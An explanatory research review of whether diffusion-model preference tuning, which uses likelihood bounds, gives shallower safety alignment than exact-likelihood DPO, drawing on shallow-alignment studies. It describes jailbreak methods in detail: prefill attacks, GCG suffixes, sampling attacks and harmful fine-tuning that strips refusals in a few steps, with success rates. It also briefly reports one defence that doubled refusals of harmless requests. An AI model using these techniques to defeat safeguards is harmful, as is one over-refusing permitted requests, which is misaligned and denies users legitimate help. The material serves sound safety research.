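# Does preference tuning without exact likelihoods yield shallower alignment?

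## What preference tuning computes and what counts as shallow alignment

Preference tuning trains a generative model to make preferred outputs more probable and rejected ones less probable. Language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can compute the exact probability of any output. Diffusion models, which make an image or a text by removing noise over many steps, provide only bounds and noisy estimates of it. Is alignment based on these approximations shallower, or easier to undo, than alignment based on exact probabilities?

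Preference tuning developed alongside language models, but it is now used on image generators too. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated, gives the example of Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model whose developers tuned its large base models on preference pairs. Diffusion models for text have also grown larger. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists open-weights families from Google and NVIDIA with up to 35 billion parameters, and another, LLaDA, that reaches 100 billion. Research on aligning diffusion models lags behind. When Liu and colleagues counted publications in January 2026, 93.5% of alignment studies dealt with large language models and 6.5% with diffusion models.

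### From likelihoods to the DPO loss

An autoregressive model generates text from left to right. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's likelihood is their product, 0.36. In practice, one adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. The likelihood is exact, and a single run of the network over the finished answer computes every factor.

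Preference tuning starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark one as preferred ($y_w$, the winner) and the other as rejected ($y_l$, the loser). The usual statistical model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that $y_w$ wins to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. In the older two-stage method, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then search for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

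$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the tuned model generates, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before tuning. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures this drift. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing outputs on which the reward model was never accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

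Because generated text is discrete, one cannot differentiate the reward through it, so developers turn to a policy gradient. They sample answers, score them, and move the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

which raises the log-likelihood of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. The usual implementation folds the KL penalty into the reward by subtracting $\beta(\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, so the log-likelihood enters twice, once in the update and once in the penalty.

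Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. The best possible solution of the penalized objective has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer one could write. But solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$. In the difference of rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model needs, it cancels. Write $\Delta(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, that is, its log-likelihood under the tuned model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. What remains is then the DPO loss, averaged over a dataset of pairs:

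$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the preference score. It states how much further the tuned model leans towards the preferred answer than the reference model does. Take one pair with these log-likelihoods:

| | Reference model | Tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
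| Preferred answer | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected answer | −40 | −43 | −3 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference score is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. This gives $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and a loss of 0.47, down from 0.69 before tuning, when both log-ratios were zero. The gradient update raises the log-likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. Its weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$, down from 0.5 before tuning, so pairs the model already ranks correctly get smaller updates.

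The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so a model that lowers the preferred answer to −45 and the rejected one to −48 has the same loss of 0.47. Nor does the loss depend on where in the answer the change occurs. The rejected answer's drop of 3 could be spread over two hundred tokens or fall entirely on the first.

### Why a diffusion model lacks the exact figure

A diffusion model learns to reverse a corruption process. For images, the corruption is Gaussian noise added to the pixel values. For text, most open models use masks. Generation starts from a row of blanks, and at each step the network predicts the missing tokens and keeps some of its predictions. Many paths lead to the same output, whether image or text, and the output's likelihood is the total probability of all those paths. Computing it for an image requires integrating over every possible series of half-denoised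 pictures, so, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) notes, applying DPO directly to whole denoising paths is intractable.

For text, suppose the answer is "she sells". The model may fill in "she" first and then predict "sells", or fill in "sells" first and then predict "she". The context differs in each case, so the two paths multiply different probabilities. Ten tokens can be filled in one at a time in about 3.6 million orders, and there are more paths if the model may fill several blanks in a single step. Each path needs its own series of network runs. An autoregressive model avoids this because only one path leads to any given text.

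This obstacle can be avoided for at least some text models. Most open masked diffusion language models choose which position to fill next by a fixed rule, such as picking the one where the network is most confident. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) proves that under such a rule only one order can produce a given text, so the enormous sum over orders reduces to a single term. To compute it, one replays generation, inserts the true tokens where the model would have sampled its own, and adds up their log-probabilities. This takes one network run per step, up to one per token. *DUEL* presents the method as a way to evaluate finished models, and tuning methods have typically used a bound on the likelihood instead.

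That bound, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), rests on Jensen's inequality, which states that an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. So one replaces the logarithm of a total over paths, which is infeasible to compute, with an average of logarithms that can be estimated from randomly drawn paths. Drawing the paths takes little compute, since it only requires corrupting the finished output.

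For an image the ELBO comes down to denoising error. Take the image $y$, add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$ to get $y_t$, and let the network guess the noise. Leaving aside terms for the two ends of the process,

$$-\mathrm{ELBO}(y) \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t)\|^2\,\big]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess and $w_t$ a weight for each noise level. The better the network denoises an image, the higher the bound on that image's likelihood. Common training practice, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, then drops the weights, and the result is strictly speaking a relative of the bound and no longer the bound itself. Diffusion-DPO, the image version of DPO, compares the denoising errors of the tuned and the reference model where the original compares log-likelihoods, as *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*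 (2026) describes.

For a masked diffusion language model, corrupting means blanking out tokens:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_t)\right] \le \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

To estimate the ELBO, one draws a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability $t$, sums the network's log-probabilities for the true tokens under the masks, and divides by $t$ to compensate for the tokens left visible. DPO then uses ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods, with four for each pair because each of the two answers is scored under two models. Policy gradients can use the same substitute. For example, *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces each token's probability in the original formula with the exponential of a per-token ELBO.

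### Bound gap and estimation noise

Substituting the ELBO for the true log-likelihood introduces two errors. The bound gap is the difference between the two quantities, and it would remain even with unlimited computing power. Estimation noise comes from averaging over a few random draws instead of all possible ones, and it shrinks as the number of draws increases.

Suppose a model generates "She sells" by filling in the two words in either order, with equal probability. Filling in from the left produces the phrase with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and filling in from the right with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The true likelihood is the average, 0.125, and its logarithm is −2.08. The ELBO averages the logarithms, −1.61 and −3.00, which gives −2.30. The bound gap is the difference, 0.22. It exists only because the network's predictions are inconsistent across orders, and it would be zero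 if the two products were equal. In general, the gap equals a KL divergence between the distribution of paths drawn by corrupting the output and the distribution of paths by which the model would have produced it.

A model that always fills in from the left has a true log-likelihood of −1.61, so the ELBO is 0.69 too low. For a model that always starts from the right, the true log-likelihood is −3.00, so the ELBO is too high and is no longer a lower bound. The ELBO bounds the likelihood of a random-order generator, which Turok and colleagues point out hardly anyone runs.

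Papers disagree about how large the discrepancy is in real models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls the ELBO an empirically tight surrogate, and *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats its bias as negligible for a well-trained model. Turok and colleagues call it loose, though their own measurements give some support to both sides. On held-out web text, the perplexity of a small masked model (the exponential of its average loss per token, lower being better) was 22.98 by the ELBO and 21.86 by the exact method. That is only about 0.05 per token in log-likelihood, but over a 200-token answer it adds up to 10, twice the entire difference that drove the DPO example above. The 10 also includes the effect of switching from random order to a fixed rule, so it is not purely a bound gap. The discrepancy also affects comparisons between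 answers. When exact likelihoods replaced ELBOs, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters picked the right option more often on all six multiple-choice tests, by up to 9.7 percentage points.

In DPO, part of this error cancels. The score subtracts the reference model's ELBO from the tuned model's ELBO for the same answer, so if each ELBO is 10 below its model's log-likelihood, the difference is still correct. Error enters the score only if tuning changes the gap between ELBO and log-likelihood. Such a change is more worrying for rejected answers than for preferred ones. When training raises the ELBO of a preferred answer, the log-likelihood must be at least as high as the new value, but when training lowers the ELBO of a rejected answer, the gap may widen while the log-likelihood stays the same.

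Single-draw estimates of the same ELBO are unbiased but can vary widely depending on which tokens are masked. In a ten-token answer with a masking level of 0.1, one token is masked on average. If the masked token is easy, with a log-probability of −0.2, the formula gives −0.2 / 0.1 = −2. If it is hard, with a log-probability of −3, the formula gives −3 / 0.1 = −30.

Averaging over many draws makes the estimate more stable but takes more compute. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LLaDA, reports needing more than 1,000 draws for a stable estimate with the formula above, and 128 with a variant that fixes the number of masked tokens in advance. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate takes at least 256 evaluations, compared with one network run for an autoregressive model. Those figures are for evaluation, whereas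 training has to compute every draw for every preference pair. Zhu and colleagues used eight draws per ELBO by default.

In DPO, noise with an average of zero does not quite cancel out over many pairs. The earlier pair had a true log-ratio difference of 5 and a loss of 0.47. If the estimate is off by +10 or −10 with equal chance, the score is 1.5 or −0.5 and the loss is 0.20 or 0.97, which averages 0.59. Because the loss is curved, symmetric noise produces a systematic error, and Zhu and colleagues show that the variance of the score bounds this error. When the estimate is off by −10, the model also appears to rank the pair the wrong way round, and the update gets a weight of 0.62 instead of the correct 0.38.

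### Three measures of shallowness

None of this establishes how deep the resulting alignment goes. An inaccurate score might weaken tuning everywhere or only slow it down, and tuning with a perfectly accurate score could still change only the first token. Depth has to be measured separately, and the standard measures come from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines alignment as shallow when it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to cause a refusal.

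Taken literally, that definition concerns where in generation the tuned model differs from the base model. To measure this, one feeds both models the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, then computes the KL divergence between their predictions for token $k$. Suppose that at the first position the tuned model gives a probability of 0.9 to "I", the start of "I cannot", and the base model gives it 0.1. With all other tokens grouped together, the divergence is 1.76. If at position 30 the two models give the most likely token 0.32 and 0.30, the divergence is about 0.001. A curve that starts high and drops towards zero, as it does for Llama 2 and Gemma, indicates shallow alignment.

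The shape of that curve can vary even when likelihoods are exact. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a related quantity, the suppression of each token in 200 rejected answers, for three language models. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 in the baseline and 9.0 after training with a staged curriculum. The order of training can therefore greatly affect depth, so comparisons between autoregressive and diffusion models have to hold it constant.

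The prefill test measures how a model behaves after the tester writes the opening of a harmful answer into its response. A shallowly aligned model continues the answer because it is past the point where it would have said "I cannot", whereas a deeply aligned model stops and refuses. The result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful output. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests, had GPT-4 score the outputs from 1 to 5, and counted only those that scored a 5. The rate depends on the judge and the threshold, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

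In the fine-tuning test, researchers train the aligned model further, either on a small set of harmful examples or on a harmless task such as summarizing dialogues, and record how quickly the attack success rate rises. If it rises within a few training steps, the alignment is fragile.

These measures can disagree because each tests something different. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings, its attack success rate was at most 4.5% under prefill but 55.2% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The KL curve reflects any change in the predictions, including changes of style that do nothing for safety. The prefill test covers only the kinds of openings that the tester thought of. Fine-tuning tests the weights, and two models could give identical outputs on every prompt yet need different numbers of gradient steps to bring the old behaviour back.

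Image models denoise from coarse structure to fine detail, so the counterpart of the KL curve over tokens compares the tuned and base models at each noise level. In the standard setup, each denoising step is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the divergence between the two models at that step is $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{base}}\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$, where the $\mu$ are the two predicted means. We can therefore measure exactly how much tuning changed each step, even though the likelihood of the whole image is intractable. Shallow alignment would show up as a large difference at the noisy early steps and almost none later.

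For a prefill test, one could add noise to an unwanted image until only its coarse layout survives, then have the tuned model finish generating from that intermediate step. The attack success rate would be how often the finished image still contains the unwanted content, as judged by a classifier or a person. The fine-tuning test needs the least adaptation. One could train the model further, on either images of the suppressed kind or harmless ones, and count the steps until the suppressed content returns.

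## Llama 2 and Gemma: shallow alignment with exact likelihoods

Qi and colleagues first identified shallow alignment in 2024, in autoregressive models, whose likelihoods are exact. They studied the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B alongside the base models they were built from. A base model has only learned to continue text. The chat versions had also gone through alignment, which usually meant supervised fine-tuning (training on written example answers) followed by preference tuning.

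### Refusal openings and what follows them

The test requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Both chat models refused almost all of them. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Since the refusals open so uniformly, the opening words alone may account for most of the safety. To check, Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with a refusal and let the models, which had had no safety training, continue. Without this opening, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as those of the chat models. The shorter "I apologize" left about 14% in both cases, perhaps because a text can easily move on from an apology to an answer. Base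 models can continue a refusal because their training data contains many examples. A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety of a chat model by making a few opening tokens more probable.

The evidence that alignment training takes this shortcut is the steep early drop in both models' KL curves, since the shortcut's existence alone would not prove it. Qi and colleagues measured the curves on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo.

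In the prefill test, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with harmful requests when it wrote the whole answer itself. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already written, it produced harmful output for 42.1% of requests, rising to 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0% with 10, 20 and 40 tokens. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. The alignment probably still has some effect after them, since even 57.0% is below the base model's 68.6% without a prefill.

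An attacker can exploit this without writing any of the answer. GCG, a common attack, searches for a string of characters to add to the request that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. It succeeded on 36.5% of the requests. Sampling many answers under different randomness settings and keeping the worst one succeeded on 54.9%, because a sample occasionally misses the refusal opening by chance.

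### Six steps of fine-tuning

Further training removed the refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of the answer, the same tokens that carried the refusal.

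Harmless data had a similar but milder effect. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 22.1%, and several hundred more steps added only about three points. Qi and colleagues suggest that openings were again the cause. The chat model assigned a very high probability to starting a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the summaries had no such preamble. Training on them therefore made large updates at the opening positions, which may have disturbed the refusals too.

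Gemma fits this account less well. Its KL curve also fell steeply after the opening, yet full training on the same summaries raised its rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, which may explain the difference. Either way, a steep KL curve alone is not enough to predict how much safety a model loses under harmless fine-tuning.

### Training on recovery

If the trouble is that alignment never reaches the later tokens, one can train on them directly. Qi and colleagues built 256 triples, each consisting of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and then minimized

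$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model saw an answer that began with instructions for a crime and broke off mid-sentence into "I cannot fulfill your request". Such texts read oddly, and human annotators would hardly write them. To preserve the model's usefulness, the training mix also contained harmless requests with the original model's own answers.

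After this training, the KL divergence from the base model stayed much higher over later tokens. The success rate of prefill attacks dropped to between 2.8% and 4.5%, depending on the length of the prefilled text. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The prefill result somewhat overstates how well the repair works, because the test closely resembles the training data. GCG and repeated sampling are fairer tests. Their attack success rates fell to 18.4% and 11.3%, a clear improvement, though a good number of attacks still succeeded. Fine-tuning the repaired model on dialogue summaries raised the rate to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

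This experiment is useful for the comparison with diffusion models mainly because it kept the architecture and the method of computing likelihoods the same. A few hundred examples of a new kind were enough to change the depth of the alignment, so inaccurate likelihoods cannot have caused the original model's shallowness. The experiment is limited because Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's alignment data. They could only add recovery training to a finished chat model, and did not test what it would do if included from the start of alignment.

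### A loss that protects the opening

Their other repair accepts that safety depends on the first tokens and protects those tokens during later fine-tuning. For a training answer $y$, the ordinary loss $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ gives way to

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

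This resembles the DPO loss, with the aligned model as the reference, but it has no rejected answer and works on each token separately. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t \rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the log-ratio inside the brackets. At the start of training, $\rho_t$ is zero and the factor is 1. Once training has made a token 2.7 times as probable as in the aligned model, $\rho_t$ is 1. The factor is then 0.95 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, which barely slows training, but 0.24 with $\beta_t = 2$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

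After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary loss. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Llama still learned to summarize dialogues almost as well as before. The results depend heavily on where the constraint applies. Setting the constraint to 0.1 at every position gave an attack success rate of 86.2% after harmful fine-tuning. Setting it to 2 at every position lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn mathematics from its training data and solved only 2.1% of the problems.

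The result also depends on warm-up. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change. Without this warm-up, the rate after harmful fine-tuning was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. The defence also only helps where the defender runs the fine-tuning, for instance when a company offers it as a service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

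### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had already put forward a broader claim about alignment, the superficial alignment hypothesis. As quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), it holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Supporters point out that a base model can become a capable assistant after training on a few examples, after changes to a few of its parameters, or with only a well-designed prompt. Lin and colleagues, who used prompting, also found that the differences between aligned and base models fade as an answer gets longer. They studied ordinary requests, so the pattern is not limited to refusals.

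Alignment can change a model's predictions deep into an answer and still be superficial in the sense of Zhou and colleagues. Their hypothesis is about what a model learns in alignment, whereas Qi and colleagues measured where in the answer Llama 2's behaviour changes. A model trained to write every reply in rhyme differs from its base model at every position, though it may have learned nothing new. Similarly, recovery training changed predictions far into the answer, but 256 examples can hardly have taught the model much that was new.

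How much of alignment is superficial seems to depend on the task. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the simple part of what alignment adds and attached it to the base model. The result matched the aligned model's safety but fell short of it on mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness. Other critics object that on many tasks a model keeps improving through long fine-tuning, which should not happen if it had all the ability beforehand. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to settle the matter by measuring how long a program is needed to get a given performance from a model. Two recent open models could already be made to perform strongly after pre-training, and post-training made the necessary program far shorter.

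The hypothesis is thus best supported for safety. If teaching a model to refuse takes only a small change because it can already write refusals, that change should be easy to reverse, however the developer computed likelihoods.

### Open models of 2025 and 2026

Most open models remain vulnerable to prefilling, though developers have had time to respond since Llama 2 came out in 2023. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that prefilling worked against every recent model it covered, including those that resisted direct requests well. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured an average attack success rate of 49.6% across several open models, with prefilled openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Its training method lowered the average to 21.7%. The rate fell to 5.5% or less for two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B but stayed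 above 83% for Llama-3-8B. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), prefilling weakened most models' safety more after ordinary supervised safety training than after an alternative that trains them to take on a safe role.

The uniform openings have also persisted. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them as a defence in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They collected a model's refusals, counted the first tokens, and then always drew the first token of a new answer from those counts. For Llama 2 this token is "I", which can begin a helpful reply just as well. They report that forcing only the first token greatly reduced harmful output under a range of jailbreaks, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as well as on older models.

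Another defence moves the critical tokens instead of spreading safety over the whole answer. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and only then a reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded the correct decision. The KL divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. Across five benchmarks of multi-message attacks, the Llama model's share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, although the model also refused twice as many harmless requests on one test. Overwriting the decision by hand could make the reply safer or less safe. The outcome still depends on a short stretch of text near the start, so an attacker who can write into the answer can still target it.

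Models differ widely in overall robustness. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma as the safest open families and Mistral, Seed-OSS and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 as the most vulnerable. All of these compute exact likelihoods. The study cautions that the developers' safety data and training methods are not directly comparable, which limits what comparing finished models can show.

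### DPO on safety pairs

The chat models above went through several kinds of training, so we cannot tell whether preference tuning caused their shallow alignment. Two studies better isolate the effect of DPO, and their prefill results are the natural comparison for diffusion models tuned with the same loss.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* started with three chat models whose built-in refusals other developers had already removed. It took its preference pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF the preferred answer is only the safer of the two, and 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In HH-RLHF "rejected" often means less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Keeping only the pairs that set a safe answer against an unsafe one left 10,931 of 92,840. For each of 400 requests, the prefill test began the model's response with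 the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from chat models with their refusals intact. They trained on about 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and tested openings of 3 to 25 tokens. Their own method replaces the DPO loss with recovery training and a separate penalty on harmful answers. It also gives extra weight to tokens such as "cannot" that turn an answer back towards refusal.

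| Source | Model | Prefill success before tuning | After DPO | After the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Llama-3-8B, refusals removed | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B, refusals removed | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| | Yi-1.5-9B, refusals removed | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 21.0% | 3.4% |
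| | Gemma-2-2B-It | 34.6% | 6.0% | 0.5% |

DPO reduced prefill success everywhere, so its effect extends beyond the first token. But it left a large gap between direct requests and prefilled ones. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, gave harmful answers to 2.1% of direct requests from one benchmark and 10.9% from another, compared with 34.2% under prefill. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the judging model read the harmful opening together with the continuation and may have rated a few answers harmful because of text the model had not written.

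The staged curriculum in the upper rows keeps the DPO loss but sorts the preference pairs from easy to hard and replaces the reference model with the current model after each of three stages. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the success rate of prefill attacks by more than half compared with standard DPO. Both methods used exact likelihoods and the same pool of pairs.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted the KL divergence by token position. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, whereas supervised training on recovery examples had a more even effect. After that supervised training, prefill attacks on Llama succeeded 7.1% of the time. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the safe answer a lower probability than the original model did. Zhao and colleagues ran DPO both with and without recovery examples but do not say which version produced the 21.0% in the table. If it was the version with recovery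 examples, ordinary DPO would have done worse.

Neither study ran a prefill test on models tuned with BeaverTails, another common safety dataset, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports results for direct requests. After DPO on 36,293 BeaverTails pairs, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 72.2% of requests on average, compared with about 22% after DPO on the smaller, cleaner set. The tuned model gave the safe answer the higher probability for 63% of held-out pairs with BeaverTails and 89% with the cleaner data. The BeaverTails figures come from single runs, but the difference of 50 percentage points is larger than any difference between training methods in the table. If a diffusion model did equally badly after DPO on BeaverTails, that would be evidence against its likelihood estimates only if an autoregressive model trained on the same pairs did clearly better.

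## Why training with exact likelihoods changes mainly the first tokens

Language models remained vulnerable to prefill attacks after DPO, even though their likelihoods were exact. Researchers have since attributed this to the reward, the model's confidence in its own continuations, the structure of the network and the preference data. Most of these causes would apply with either exact or estimated likelihoods, but several depend on the model generating text from left to right.

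### The harm horizon

Later tokens may get no training signal because the harmfulness of the answer no longer depends on them. Young turns this idea into a theorem in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (2026). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage method with a reward model. Young gives every complete answer $y$ a harm score $H(y)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average harm plus a KL penalty for diverging from the base model, which is the earlier penalized objective with $-H$ as the reward.

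Stop the model after token $t$ and let $h_t$ be the average harm of the finished answer if the model writes the rest itself. Before the first token this is the model's overall average harm, $h_0$. After the last token it is the harm of the actual answer. Each token shifts the expectation by $d_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and the shifts add up:

$$H(y) = h_0 + \sum_t d_t$$

Given the tokens before it, a shift averages zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average of $h_t$ over all possible next tokens. The sequence of $h_t$ is therefore a martingale.

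The gradient of the average harm is the policy gradient $\mathbb{E}[H(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. Both factors are sums over positions, so one can multiply them out and look at each pair, a shift at position $s$ with a log-probability gradient at position $t$. If $s$ comes before $t$, the shift is already fixed when the model picks token $t$, and the log-probability gradient averages to zero over the possible tokens because their probabilities always add up to one. If $s$ comes after $t$, the shift averages to zero. Only the pairs with $s = t$ remain:

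$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position thus receives a signal only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

For example, a model might answer a harmful request with two tokens. The first is "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Sure", the second is "here" with probability 0.9 and "but" with probability 0.1. Only "Sure here" counts as harmful, so the expected harm at the start is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. It rises to 0.9 after "Sure" and falls to 0 after "No".

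Logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. In their gradient, the covariance for a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in expected harm. At the first position this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.216. At the second it gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, but only 60% of the model's samples reach that situation, which reduces the signal to 0.054. The first token's signal is four times as large. Once training has reduced the probability of "Sure" to 0.01, the two signals are 0.0089 and 0.0009, a ratio of ten, because the model rarely reaches the situation in which the second token matters.

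Suppose instead that "Sure but" is as harmful as "Sure here". Then the second token doesn't affect the harm, so its covariance is exactly zero. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of opening tokens that determines the harm, and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient. A graded version of this result covers openings that almost determine the harm. The size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most proportional to the square root of the average $d_t^2$, so it shrinks as the shifts get smaller.

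The same conclusion follows without gradients. The optimum of the penalized objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. If the reward depends only on the first $k$ tokens, all continuations of the same opening get the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. The optimal model is therefore identical to the reference model after token $k$, and more accurate likelihoods would only bring training closer to this shallow optimum.

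In practice, the horizon is blurred. An opening such as "Sure, here is" contains nothing harmful, and it settles the outcome only because the model almost never switches to a refusal afterwards. Transformers also use the same weights at every position, so an update meant for the first token changes later predictions as well. Young predicts that these side effects do not improve safety, since deep inside a harmful answer they may raise the KL divergence from the base model above zero without changing the probability of switching to a refusal. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test this prediction.

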